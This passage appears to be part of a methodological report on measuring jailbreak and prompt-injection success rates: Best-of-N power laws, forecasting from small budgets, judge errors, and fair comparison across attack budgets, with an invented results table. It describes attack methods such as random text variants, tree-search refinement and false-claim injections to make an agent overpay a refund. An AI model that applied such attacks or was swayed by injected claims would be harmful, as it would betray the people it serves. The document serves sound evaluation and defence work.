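Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, compared two defences for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, on 100 harmful requests with 100 attempts at each. One defence, SAGE, has the model assess a request before answering it, and it stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. The classifier let through about 20 times as many attempts, but they were concentrated on a few requests. If those successes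 had been spread evenly, the attacker would have succeeded on nearly all 100 requests.

### The power law in repeated jailbreaks

The best-known measurements of this growth come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack, which the Fair-ASR tests also used, scrambles letters and changes capitals at random, sends the result, and repeats until something works. They tried up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once, 41% within 100 variants and 78% within 10,000. For many of the models they tested, the success rate after N variants roughly followed

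−log(ASR@N) = a · N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in N multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. A curve through the Claude figures for 100 and 10,000 variants has b at about 0.28 and a factor of about 0.53. It gives 62% at 1,000 variants and 88% at 100,000. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of goals not yet achieved, so that share also shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase.

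For a single goal, the formula predicts an exponential decline in the chance of failure rather than a power law, because each extra attempt multiplies that chance by 1 − p. With p = 0.05, going from 100 attempts to 200 cuts the remaining chance of failure by a factor of about 170. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) looked at the same jailbreak data one request at a time and found this exponential decline, with the power law appearing only in the average over requests.

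One explanation is that some goals have a very small probability p of success on each attempt. After k attempts, an attacker has probably achieved the goals with p well above 1/k and probably not those with p well below it. The share of goals not yet achieved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k. If many goals have a tiny p, that share shrinks slowly, even though the chance that any one goal remains unachieved falls exponentially with k, at a rate set by its p.

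In the simplest case, the goals' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected share not yet achieved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. By comparison, a single goal with p = 0.5 would remain unachieved after nine attempts less than 0.2% of the time. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law with exponent b holds for large k if and only if the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. When b is smaller, more goals have p near zero and the success rate rises more slowly.

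This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than any power law. The attack broke the model on every request within the budget, so the set contained no very hard requests to slow the rise.

Small tests are least informative about the goals that matter most at large budgets. If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, the per-attempt success probability p could be zero, or it could be as high as about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker would never succeed if p were zero, but would almost certainly succeed at least once if p were 3%.

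### SABER: forecasting large budgets from small ones

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the January 2026 paper mentioned earlier, presents a method for making such forecasts, SABER. Below, n is the number of attempts per goal that the testers have made, and N is the larger number of attempts for which they want to predict the success rate.

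1. The testers make n attempts at each goal and count the successes.
2. They fit a Beta distribution to the goals' success probabilities. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with a density proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹. The parameter α controls how many goals lie near zero, and β how many lie near one. The fit uses the raw counts, so it allows for the fact that three successes in 100 attempts don't establish a p of exactly 3%.
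3. They average 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over the fitted curve. For large N, the result is approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N⁻ᵅ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on N, so α alone sets the speed of growth. This is again a power law, with α in the role of b.

4. The testers remove the bracket by using the rate they have already measured at n attempts. Dividing the law for N by the law for n cancels it and leaves the "anchored" forecast:

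ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)ᵅ

Suppose an attack achieves 75% of the goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the value the paper found for random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini. For 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.37 is about 0.43, so about 43% of the remaining 25% of goals should still be unachieved. That is 10.7% of all the goals, which gives a forecast success rate of 89.3%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* forecasts 89.4% for this attack, and the true rate was 92.6%.

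The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across attacks, models and judges. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 69% of the previously unachieved goals still unachieved at α = 0.16, but only about 10% at α = 0.99. Two attacks with similar success rates at 100 attempts can therefore diverge quickly, or change rank, at larger budgets.

The paper tested the method on 159 goals in 12 settings, combining three attacks, two models and two judges. It used 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true success rates. Forecasts of the rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per goal, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The baseline put each goal's observed success rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of attempts. It was systematically too low because any goal with no success in 100 attempts had a p of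 zero, so its predicted success rate stayed at zero however many attempts were made.

An average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but five of the 12 settings were easy because the true rate was above 98%, which left little room for error. The worst forecast was 82.5% against a true rate of 88.6%, and nine of the 12 forecasts were too low.

The paper also checked whether a Beta distribution fitted the data. Nine of the 12 settings passed, one was marginal and two failed, apparently because too many goals had success rates near 0 or 1. The forecasts for the two failures were still within 2.3 points. Passing doesn't guarantee a good fit, because the check uses measured success counts, and goals so hard that no attempt succeeded are hard to tell apart.

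A Beta distribution also gives no goal a success probability of exactly zero, so every forecast approaches 100% as N grows. But some goals may be impossible, for instance because a filter always blocks them. If a share π of the goals can never be achieved, the curve levels off at 1 − π. The paper gives a version of the law with this ceiling, but testers still have to estimate π from the goals on which no attempt has succeeded.

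With a fixed number of attempts, testing more goals may be better than making more attempts at each. In the paper's simulation with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

### Is it really a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes that the growth follows a power law with a fixed exponent. It applies a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps by jumping over barriers of random height. Here, each goal has a baseline barrier set by safety training, and each variant of the prompt adds a random barrier. Five fitted numbers describe how these barriers vary across goals.

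In practice, the trap model differs from SABER on the hardest goals. In the trap model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across goals, so fewer goals have a p extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution. The exponent should therefore rise as the budget grows. In one experiment, it rose from about 0.1 at two variants to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

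Biroli fitted the trap model and the Beta distribution to tests with up to 100 variants and predicted the share of goals that would survive up to 10,000. On two open models, the trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta distribution's by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. But the trap model's fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 responses per goal, to predict the result of 10,000. The trap model may describe the growth better, but this experiment doesn't show that it reduces the number of responses needed.

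If the exponent does rise, forecasts that hold it fixed should be too low. Most of SABER's errors are in that direction. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated their power law from 1,000 text variants to 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, and their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. Neither pattern proves the trap model right, but a tester who uses a fixed exponent should expect to underestimate the success rate of an attacker who keeps sampling, unless some goals are impossible.

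The end of a budget curve can also be misleading because the list of goals is finite. Once only the hardest goal is left, the curve follows that goal's exponential decline and suddenly steepens. Other researchers had reported this steepening as a change in the law. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the goals, the steepening came later in larger subsets, as expected if the length of the list causes it.

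The experiments covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments added noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do. However, a check that changed letters instead supported the same general form. The fitted barriers also depended on the judge.

### Fresh variants and repeated responses

An attacker with ten target calls can send ten variants of a prompt once each or send one variant ten times. The trap model treats these as two budgets, N variants and M responses to each. If q is the chance that one response to a particular variant succeeds, then for one goal

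P(success) = 1 − [average over variants of (1 − q)ᴹ]ᴺ

Suppose 10% of variants always work and the rest never do. Trying ten different variants once each would succeed 65% of the time, but sampling ten responses to a single variant would succeed only 10% of the time. If every variant instead had a 10% chance on each response, both approaches would succeed 65% of the time. The average chance per response is 10% in every case, so the success rate for a goal also depends on how much its variants differ, just as the success rate across a test depends on how much the goals differ.

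With actual prompts, the success rate rises both because the model's responses vary by chance and because the attacker varies the text. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time, so chance played a large part. Varying the text did too. Within 500 attempts, it achieved between 3.5 and 22 times as many goals on three leading models as resending the plain request.

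For the same number of target calls, fresh variants always do at least as well on average as repeats, but repeats can require less computation because the model doesn't have to process the prompt again. For one small model, Biroli calculated that an attacker should take about four responses per variant if processing a prompt takes as much computation as generating one response. A test report should give both the number of variants and the number of responses per variant, since "1,000 attempts" could mean 1,000 variants with one response each or ten variants with 100 each.

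Attempts can also be copies of each other, as Zhang and colleagues found in their own experiment. One of their attacks used a fixed template, and they had turned off the target's random sampling, so 100 responses to a request amounted to one attempt repeated 100 times. The fault was hard to notice because every response was genuine. They turned sampling on and reran everything.

As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. Their corrected tests scored between 0.97 and 1. A low score doesn't always mean a fault, because a filter may return the same standard refusal every time.

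Randomness in the defence also gives an attacker extra chances. SAGE's assessment of a request is part of the same randomly sampled response as the answer, so the safety decision can change with each attempt. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict on the same text. They measured only its effect on attacks, not the delay it adds or the harmless requests it might block.

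When the attempts really are different, testers can estimate the rate for any smaller budget from stored results without running the attack again. If s of M stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M. With three successes in 100 attempts, a budget of ten has a 27% chance. Averaging this over goals gives a smoother budget curve than counting the first ten attempts in the order they happened. It needs no assumption about the distribution of p, but it stops at the number of attempts the testers actually made.

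### When attempts depend on one another

All these formulas assume that one attempt doesn't influence the next. That is reasonable for an attacker who sends random variants, even if they designed the method of generating them around the defence. The assumption fails for an attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the last response. Such an attacker may learn, so that p rises from one attempt to the next, or may keep rewording an idea that can't work.

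Additional attempts can add very little to the success rate if they only reword the same few strategies. Suppose an attacker knows three strategies, each with an independent 20% chance of working for a given goal, and rewording a strategy never changes whether it works. A hundred prompts built on these strategies would achieve at most 49% of the goals (1 − 0.8³). Treating the prompts as 100 independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would predict almost 100%.

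Automated attackers seem to repeat themselves in this way. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two tools that train a model to write prompt injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. The researchers used a language model to describe the strategies behind each tool's successful injections, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after the first two of nine stages. A tool rewarded for finding new strategies reached about 0.6.

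The repetition may also explain why the larger of two collections of injections led to the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. After the researchers trained the target to resist each collection, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on PISmith's injections and 11 of 40 against the model trained on RL-Hammer's. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test was small and the 40 tasks were known weak spots. The result still suggests that the number of working attacks is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a tester has found.

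Both tools had safeguards meant to encourage variety, but these compared wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

Adaptive jailbreaks often succeed early or not at all. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. In one attack, a model developed a tree of candidate prompts and refined the most promising branches. The first step produced 247 of this attack's 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1. Another attack, which refined prompts in sequence, achieved most of its successes against Opus 4.8 in the first two rounds.

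Franco concludes that more refinement brings diminishing returns. The data support this only over a short range, because the tree search stopped after three steps. Each step also included several candidate prompts, so a success at the first step may have taken more than one call to the target. Early successes also do not show that the attacker had stopped learning. When goals differ in difficulty, even independent attempts produce most of their successes early, because they achieve the easy goals first.

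*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports similar early gains with budgets of 10 to 100 attempts per goal, but attacks on its stronger targets needed much larger budgets. In the swarm attacks on Gemini 4 Argon described earlier, the success rate was still climbing steeply between 150 and 320 attempts. Early saturation is common but not universal, and the success rate against a robust model may stay flat at first and rise later.

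### When is extrapolation to an untested tier defensible?

Extrapolating to more attempts is defensible only if the attack, feedback, target, goals and judge stay the same and the attempts are distinct and independent. A forecast from random variants can't predict what happens when the attacker obtains the weights, starts revising prompts or poisons the training data.

The extrapolation should also be modest. SABER's main test and the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues both covered a tenfold increase in attempts. Before forecasting beyond their data, testers can check the method on the data they have, for example by fitting the first 20 attempts per goal and comparing the forecast for 100 attempts with the measured rate. With only a few dozen goals, they should publish a range instead of a single figure.

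The email assistant's medium and high prompt-injection budgets were 25 and 500 emails. Suppose random variants of an email achieve 30% of the goals within 25 attempts, and we can't tell from the data whether α is 0.2 or 0.4. The anchored formula then forecasts 62% or 79% at 500 emails. But the true rate will stay at 30% if none of the remaining goals is achievable. A range from 30% to 79% is too wide to certify the assistant, but it may give its owner enough reason to run the larger test.

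Even that range applies only to an attacker who sends random variants. A high-tier attacker can see whether the confidential figure arrives and revise the next email, so only a test with an adaptive attacker can measure that tier. The forecast can still serve as an estimated minimum for the tier's best attack, because an attacker who can revise emails can also send random ones.

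## When can success rates at different budgets be compared?

Testers can compare two success rates if both accurately estimate the same kind of quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the goals, the definition of success and the attacker's conditions, including the budget. Survival rates in medicine similarly depend on how long patients are followed. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three, the new drug may be no better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't settle the question.

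### A comparison of 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. One, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged but varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues, who introduced it, collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model chose the most harmful-looking response, a judge decided whether it counted as a success, and the reported success rate was 89%. For the gradient attack GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps, generated one response per request, and reported 31%. They concluded that their method was more effective.

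The 89% is roughly the share of goals achieved at least once in 392 responses, whereas the 31% is the share achieved with a single response. A goal with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two rates don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which sends the target 392 of the 500 prompts from GCG's search so that GCG also gets 392 responses.

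They then tested the effect of the settings by collecting 49 responses per request at each one. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals achieved at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many goals but raised it slightly above zero for others. The average hardly changed, but those small chances added up over 49 responses.

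Repeating a plain request is therefore a stronger baseline than it looks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unaltered requests from another group's benchmark, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The benchmark's own baseline, with one response per request, was 31%. Its best jailbreak reached 88% within about 50 tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. But a jailbreak that does no better than sending the plain request 50 times adds complexity without improving the attack.

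These figures illustrate points about measurement and don't describe the robustness of current models. They also have a flaw that equal budgets can't fix. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless, and a model that answers such a request harmlessly shouldn't count as jailbroken, however many tries it took. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline.

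### Why one shared budget isn't enough

Giving every attack the same budget makes the success rates comparable, but which attack scores higher can still depend on the budget. He and colleagues found that with five target calls on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% and Best-of-N had 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The next table gives success rates for four of their attacks on another set of 100 harmful requests, averaged over five target models.

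| Target calls | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% | 65.4% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% |

PAIR ranked last of eight attacks with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. It would rank above Best-of-N in a paper that tested only at five calls, but 24 percentage points behind it in one that tested only at 100. Both results would be correct for their budgets, so a report should publish success rates across the whole range of budgets.

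The ranking of systems can also change with the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the PAIR attack against Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The attack did better against the safety-trained version when it had little computation, but better against the original when it had more. A buyer who saw results at only one budget could therefore have sound evidence for choosing either model, depending on the budget.

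Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, against 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per goal and DeepInception only one. When both could generate five, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. For that comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the reversal reflects both the new budgets and the change in how the rewriting attack used its budget.

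### Comparisons that hold

The simplest valid comparison is between two systems tested in the same tier, with the same attacks, goals, budget and judge. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

The attacker model also has to stay the same. When He et al. replaced their 7-billion-parameter Qwen attacker with a Mistral model of the same size, the average success rate of the AutoDAN attack rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. On the other set of requests, the same change lowered Rainbow Teaming's rate from 77.2% to 66.4%. If two laboratories test two systems with different attacker models, a gap of 10 or 20 points may come entirely from the difference between the attackers.

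Testers can also compare attack success rates on one system across nested tiers, where each attacker can do everything the weaker one can. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for this older model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The rate rises more slowly than it would if all goals were equally hard, in which case the repeated-attempt formula predicts 99% at 100 attempts.

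Another approach fixes the success rate and compares the budgets needed to reach it, as C@0.5 does for computation. He and colleagues did this in target calls for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | Calls to reach 30% | Calls to reach 60% | Calls to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| TAP | 2 | 8 | 89 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 3 | 11 | 82 |
| PAIR | 3 | 13 | More than 100 |
| GPTFuzzer | 5 | 53 | More than 100 |

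If an attack fails 100 times, its result is "more than 100 attempts", and leaving it out would bias the comparison. The averages from the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues have this problem because they cover only teams that eventually succeeded. Those teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a defence that classified text, and 506 against one that used an LLM as the detector. If the second defence also stopped more teams entirely, the true gap is larger than the gap between these averages. The number of submissions also varied enormously between teams, so a few persistent teams could account for much of either average. A median that counts each unsuccessful team as "more than" the number of submissions it made would avoid both problems.

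Success rates at unequal budgets can sometimes be compared. Suppose an attacker achieves 10% of the goals against assistant A with 100 calls, and the same attacker achieves 30% against assistant B with the first call alone. A's rate at one call can't exceed 10%, and B's rate at 100 calls can't be below 30%, so apart from sampling error, A is safer at every budget from 1 to 100. This works only when the system that faced the larger budget has the lower rate. For the same reason, a higher success rate for GCG with one response than for generation exploitation with 392 would have been evidence that GCG was the stronger attack, but GCG's lower rate doesn't show which attack is stronger.

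### Giving each group the same number of attacks

Budgets can also become unequal within a single test, when testers write more attacks of one kind than another. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built a prompt injection benchmark in which this happens and then corrected for it. In each of its 90 cases, an outsider tries to corrupt a task the agent is already doing. In one, a customer wants a refund of $1,074.99 when the order record allows $899.99. The customer can submit evidence containing either an instruction to pay the larger sum or a false claim that would justify paying it, for instance about company policy, the consequences of refusing, or the amount already authorised.

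Each case has up to three attacks that give a direct instruction and up to 15 that make a false claim. On average over five models, at least one instruction worked in 22.4 of the 90 cases, and at least one false claim worked in 48.6. The difference may come from the larger number of attempts with false claims, so it doesn't show that a single false claim is more dangerous than a single instruction.

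Zhang, Bertran and colleagues therefore calculated success rates for three attacks of each type per case, chosen at random from those available. Instructions would then succeed in 24.8% of cases and false claims in 33.3%, a difference of 8.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 15.0). Most of the original 29-point gap came from the unequal numbers of attacks, but false claims still do better. With a defence that detects and removes suspicious text, three attacks of each type would succeed in 5.5% of cases for instructions and 16.7% for false claims, a difference of 11.2 points.

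Two attacks can be tried the same number of times but have different goals, because not every kind of false claim made sense in every case. Over all available cases, claims about rules succeeded 21.2% of the time and claims about the current state 18.6%. In the 37 cases that had attacks of every kind, claims about the current state succeeded more often, at 21.8% compared with 15.0% for claims about rules. A comparison between attacks therefore needs the same goals as well as the same number of tries.

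### Judge errors that grow with the budget

A judge that is accurate enough for one response may be useless for 200. Suppose it wrongly marks 0.5% of failed responses as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts at a goal is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ᵏ

This gives 0.5% for one attempt, 4.9% for ten and 63% for 200. Suppose also that an attacker can achieve at most 20% of the goals, however long they try. The success rate reported by the judge would still rise from about 24% at ten attempts to about 71% at 200, even though the attacker gained nothing after the first few tries.

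In practice, a judge tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of response, so false successes are concentrated on certain goals and the total grows more slowly. But testers usually stop work on a goal at its first success, which makes the errors harder to find afterwards. If the judge wrongly reports a success on call 12, the attack stops there, and the results don't show whether it would have succeeded on call 40.

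*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' errors affect some attacks much more than others. People labelled 6,642 responses to jailbreaks that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and by the paper's counts they rated only 1,437 of them harmful. (The text swaps the corresponding percentages, 78% and 22%, but it also says that labels became rarer as the harm rating rose, which supports the counts.) False successes especially inflated the results of Best-of-N, which makes many attempts per request. Four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The test was harsh because the sample excluded responses that the first judge had recognised as refusals, but the responses marked as harmful are the ones that matter when an attack needs only one success.

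The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. If precision is 40%, a reported 90% becomes 36%. The paper also recommends collecting several apparent successes per goal. With the judge in the example above, requiring two successes in 200 attempts would cut the chance of wrongly counting a goal as achieved from 63% to 26%, and requiring three would cut it to 8%. However, a goal the attacker really achieved only once would no longer count. A person can avoid this trade-off by checking each reported success before the attack stops. For 100 goals with 200 attempts each, the person would review at most about 100 false alarms instead of reading 20,000 responses.

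Using the same judge for two systems doesn't make their errors equal. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures it wrongly accepts, then the reported rate for single attempts is on average

t · a + f · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The two systems are equally safe, but their reported rates differ by 14 points. The researchers also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other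 models. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

A judge's errors also depend on its criteria. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for standard refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the goals as achieved, while a model that assessed the content of the answers counted 2.7%. In 31 of 50 selected responses, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The attack ranked first of eight when judged by refusal phrases and last when judged by content.

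For prompt injection, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues used a program to judge harms that were definite values, such as an amount or a recipient, and a model only to judge free text. Human reviewers agreed with 173 of 178 automatic verdicts. That is good for a single run but not precise enough for a large budget. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly accepts fewer than 0.5% of failures, testers would need to check about 600 failed responses without finding an error.

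### What zero successes can show

The same arithmetic limits what a perfect result can show. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success probability p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the upper bound p is about 3/n. The Claude Code test with no successes had 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.42%. But if ten runs of a scenario nearly always turn out the same way, they provide little more information than one run, and the bound based on 72 scenarios is about 4%.

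The truth lies between these figures, and its position depends on how strongly runs of the same scenario resemble one another. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them, n runs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 720 runs are worth about 131, and the upper bound is 2.3%. A test with no successes can't reveal ρ, since every run gave the same result, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios.

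Neither bound covers attacks that the testers didn't try. The calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample from a population of similar ones, and a newly invented attack falls outside that population.

Reports on browser agents show why it matters whether a success rate is per attempt or per environment. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 environments with ten attempts in each. With safeguards on, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, or about six of 1,290. If all six occurred in one environment, 0.8% of the environments were vulnerable. If each occurred in a different environment, 4.7% were. With safeguards on and the model's reasoning off, no attempt succeeded. The Decoder also reports no successes for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In both cases, the upper bound on the share of vulnerable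 scenarios is 2.3%, so these two results can't show that either configuration is safer.

### Comparing goal by goal

When two systems face the same goals, comparing them goal by goal is more informative than comparing their averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for testing language models, recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors.

Suppose an attacker tries the same 100 goals against two assistants, A and B. The attacker achieves 30 goals against both, 15 only against A and 5 only against B, and fails at the other 50 against both. The success rates are 45% against A and 35% against B. If the two rates came from separate sets of goals, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 23 percentage points. That range includes zero, so the assistants might be equally safe. When the results are paired by goal, the interval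 is about 1 to 19 points. Pairing removes the uncertainty from goals that are easy or hard for both assistants, and leaves only the uncertainty from the 20 goals on which they differ.

The same variance gives the number of goals a test needs. If D is the share of goals on which the systems differ and d is the difference in success rates that the testers want to detect, they need about

7.84 · (D − d²) / d²

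goals for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With D at 20%, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 150 goals and a difference of 5 points takes about 620. Extra attempts at the same goals can't replace them.

Most adversarial tests make many attempts per goal, and those attempts aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. Its remedy for related items is to resample whole questions. For an attack test, this method, a bootstrap, works as follows:

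1. Draw 100 goals at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each goal drawn, keep every attempt against both systems.
3. Recalculate the two success rates and their difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues used 10,000 such draws for the intervals quoted above. A study by He and colleagues used 2,000 to check its budget curves. The broad pattern held, but the intervals for some attacks overlapped at particular budgets, so the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from small gaps. They also note that their intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Running the attacks again, sampling the target again or using another judge would add uncertainty that resampling stored results doesn't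 measure.

Ranking many systems at once raises the risk of finding false differences. Six models make 15 pairs, and if the pairs were independent and all the models equally safe, at least one pair would look significantly different at the 5% threshold more than half the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 exam questions. Claims about their ranking held up only with both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which gives 0.33% for 15 pairs. Attack tests rarely have anywhere near 1,497 goals, so a ranking of six systems with 50 goals each is likely to contain positions that are due to chance.

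### Why attack types need separate results

Even with these methods, it isn't sensible to average the success rates for prompt injection, data poisoning and gradient attacks. Suppose one assistant has rates of 40%, 10% and 70%, and another has 10%, 60% and 50%. Both average 40%. A company that trains only on data it has written itself should prefer the second assistant, because poisoning through outside data isn't a threat to it. A company that accepts training data from strangers but whose assistant reads no outside email might prefer the first.

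An average also depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers included. Adding a second gradient attack to a set of three would give gradient attacks half the weight in the average, even if the assistant stayed the same. The weights would be meaningful only if they matched how often real attackers use each method. Nobody knows those frequencies, and they would change as soon as attackers discovered which method worked.

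The average success rate can mislead even when every attack has the same goals and number of steps. After Qwen3-4B received extra safety training, the average across the three jailbreaks in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study rose from 73% to 75%, which suggests that the training made the model slightly less safe. But the highest of the three rates fell, as described earlier, so an attacker who could choose the most effective jailbreak would have succeeded less often.

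Ranking the attack types by success rate is no better. The pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues had a higher success rate than the swarm attack on Gemini 4 Argon, but this doesn't show that poisoning is the greater danger. The two attacks targeted different systems, had different goals and require different kinds of access. Doubling one attacker's budget would also change that attacker's success rate without changing the other's.

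One system is safer than another overall only if it does at least as well in every tier and better in at least one. When the results are mixed, the owner has to decide which attackers matter most. If the owner can estimate how often each attacker will appear and how much damage a successful attack would do, they can calculate an expected loss for each system. Those estimates should be reported beside the success rates so that readers can dispute them.

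### A results table

The table below gives invented results for the email assistant, using the budgets set out earlier. Each of the 50 goals is to get a particular confidential figure sent to an outside address. A program searches the outgoing mail for the figure, and a person reviews every success it reports. If the reviewer rejects one, the attack continues. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals unless otherwise noted in the entry.

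| Tier | Access | Budget per goal | Attack | Goals | Success rate | Judge error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, low | Can email the owner | 1 email | Published template | 50 | 0% (at most 6%) | Nothing to review | 50 target calls |
| Injection, medium | Same, sees whether the figure arrives | 25 emails | Attacker model revises each email | 50 | 10% (3–22%) | 1 of 6 reported successes false | 1,185 target calls |
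| Injection, high | Same as medium | 500 emails | Same as medium | 50 | 30% (18–45%) | 3 of 18 false | 19,560 target calls |
| Gradient, low | Has the weights, can send one email | No search | Published attack text | 50 | 2% (0–11%) | 0 of 1 false | 50 target calls |
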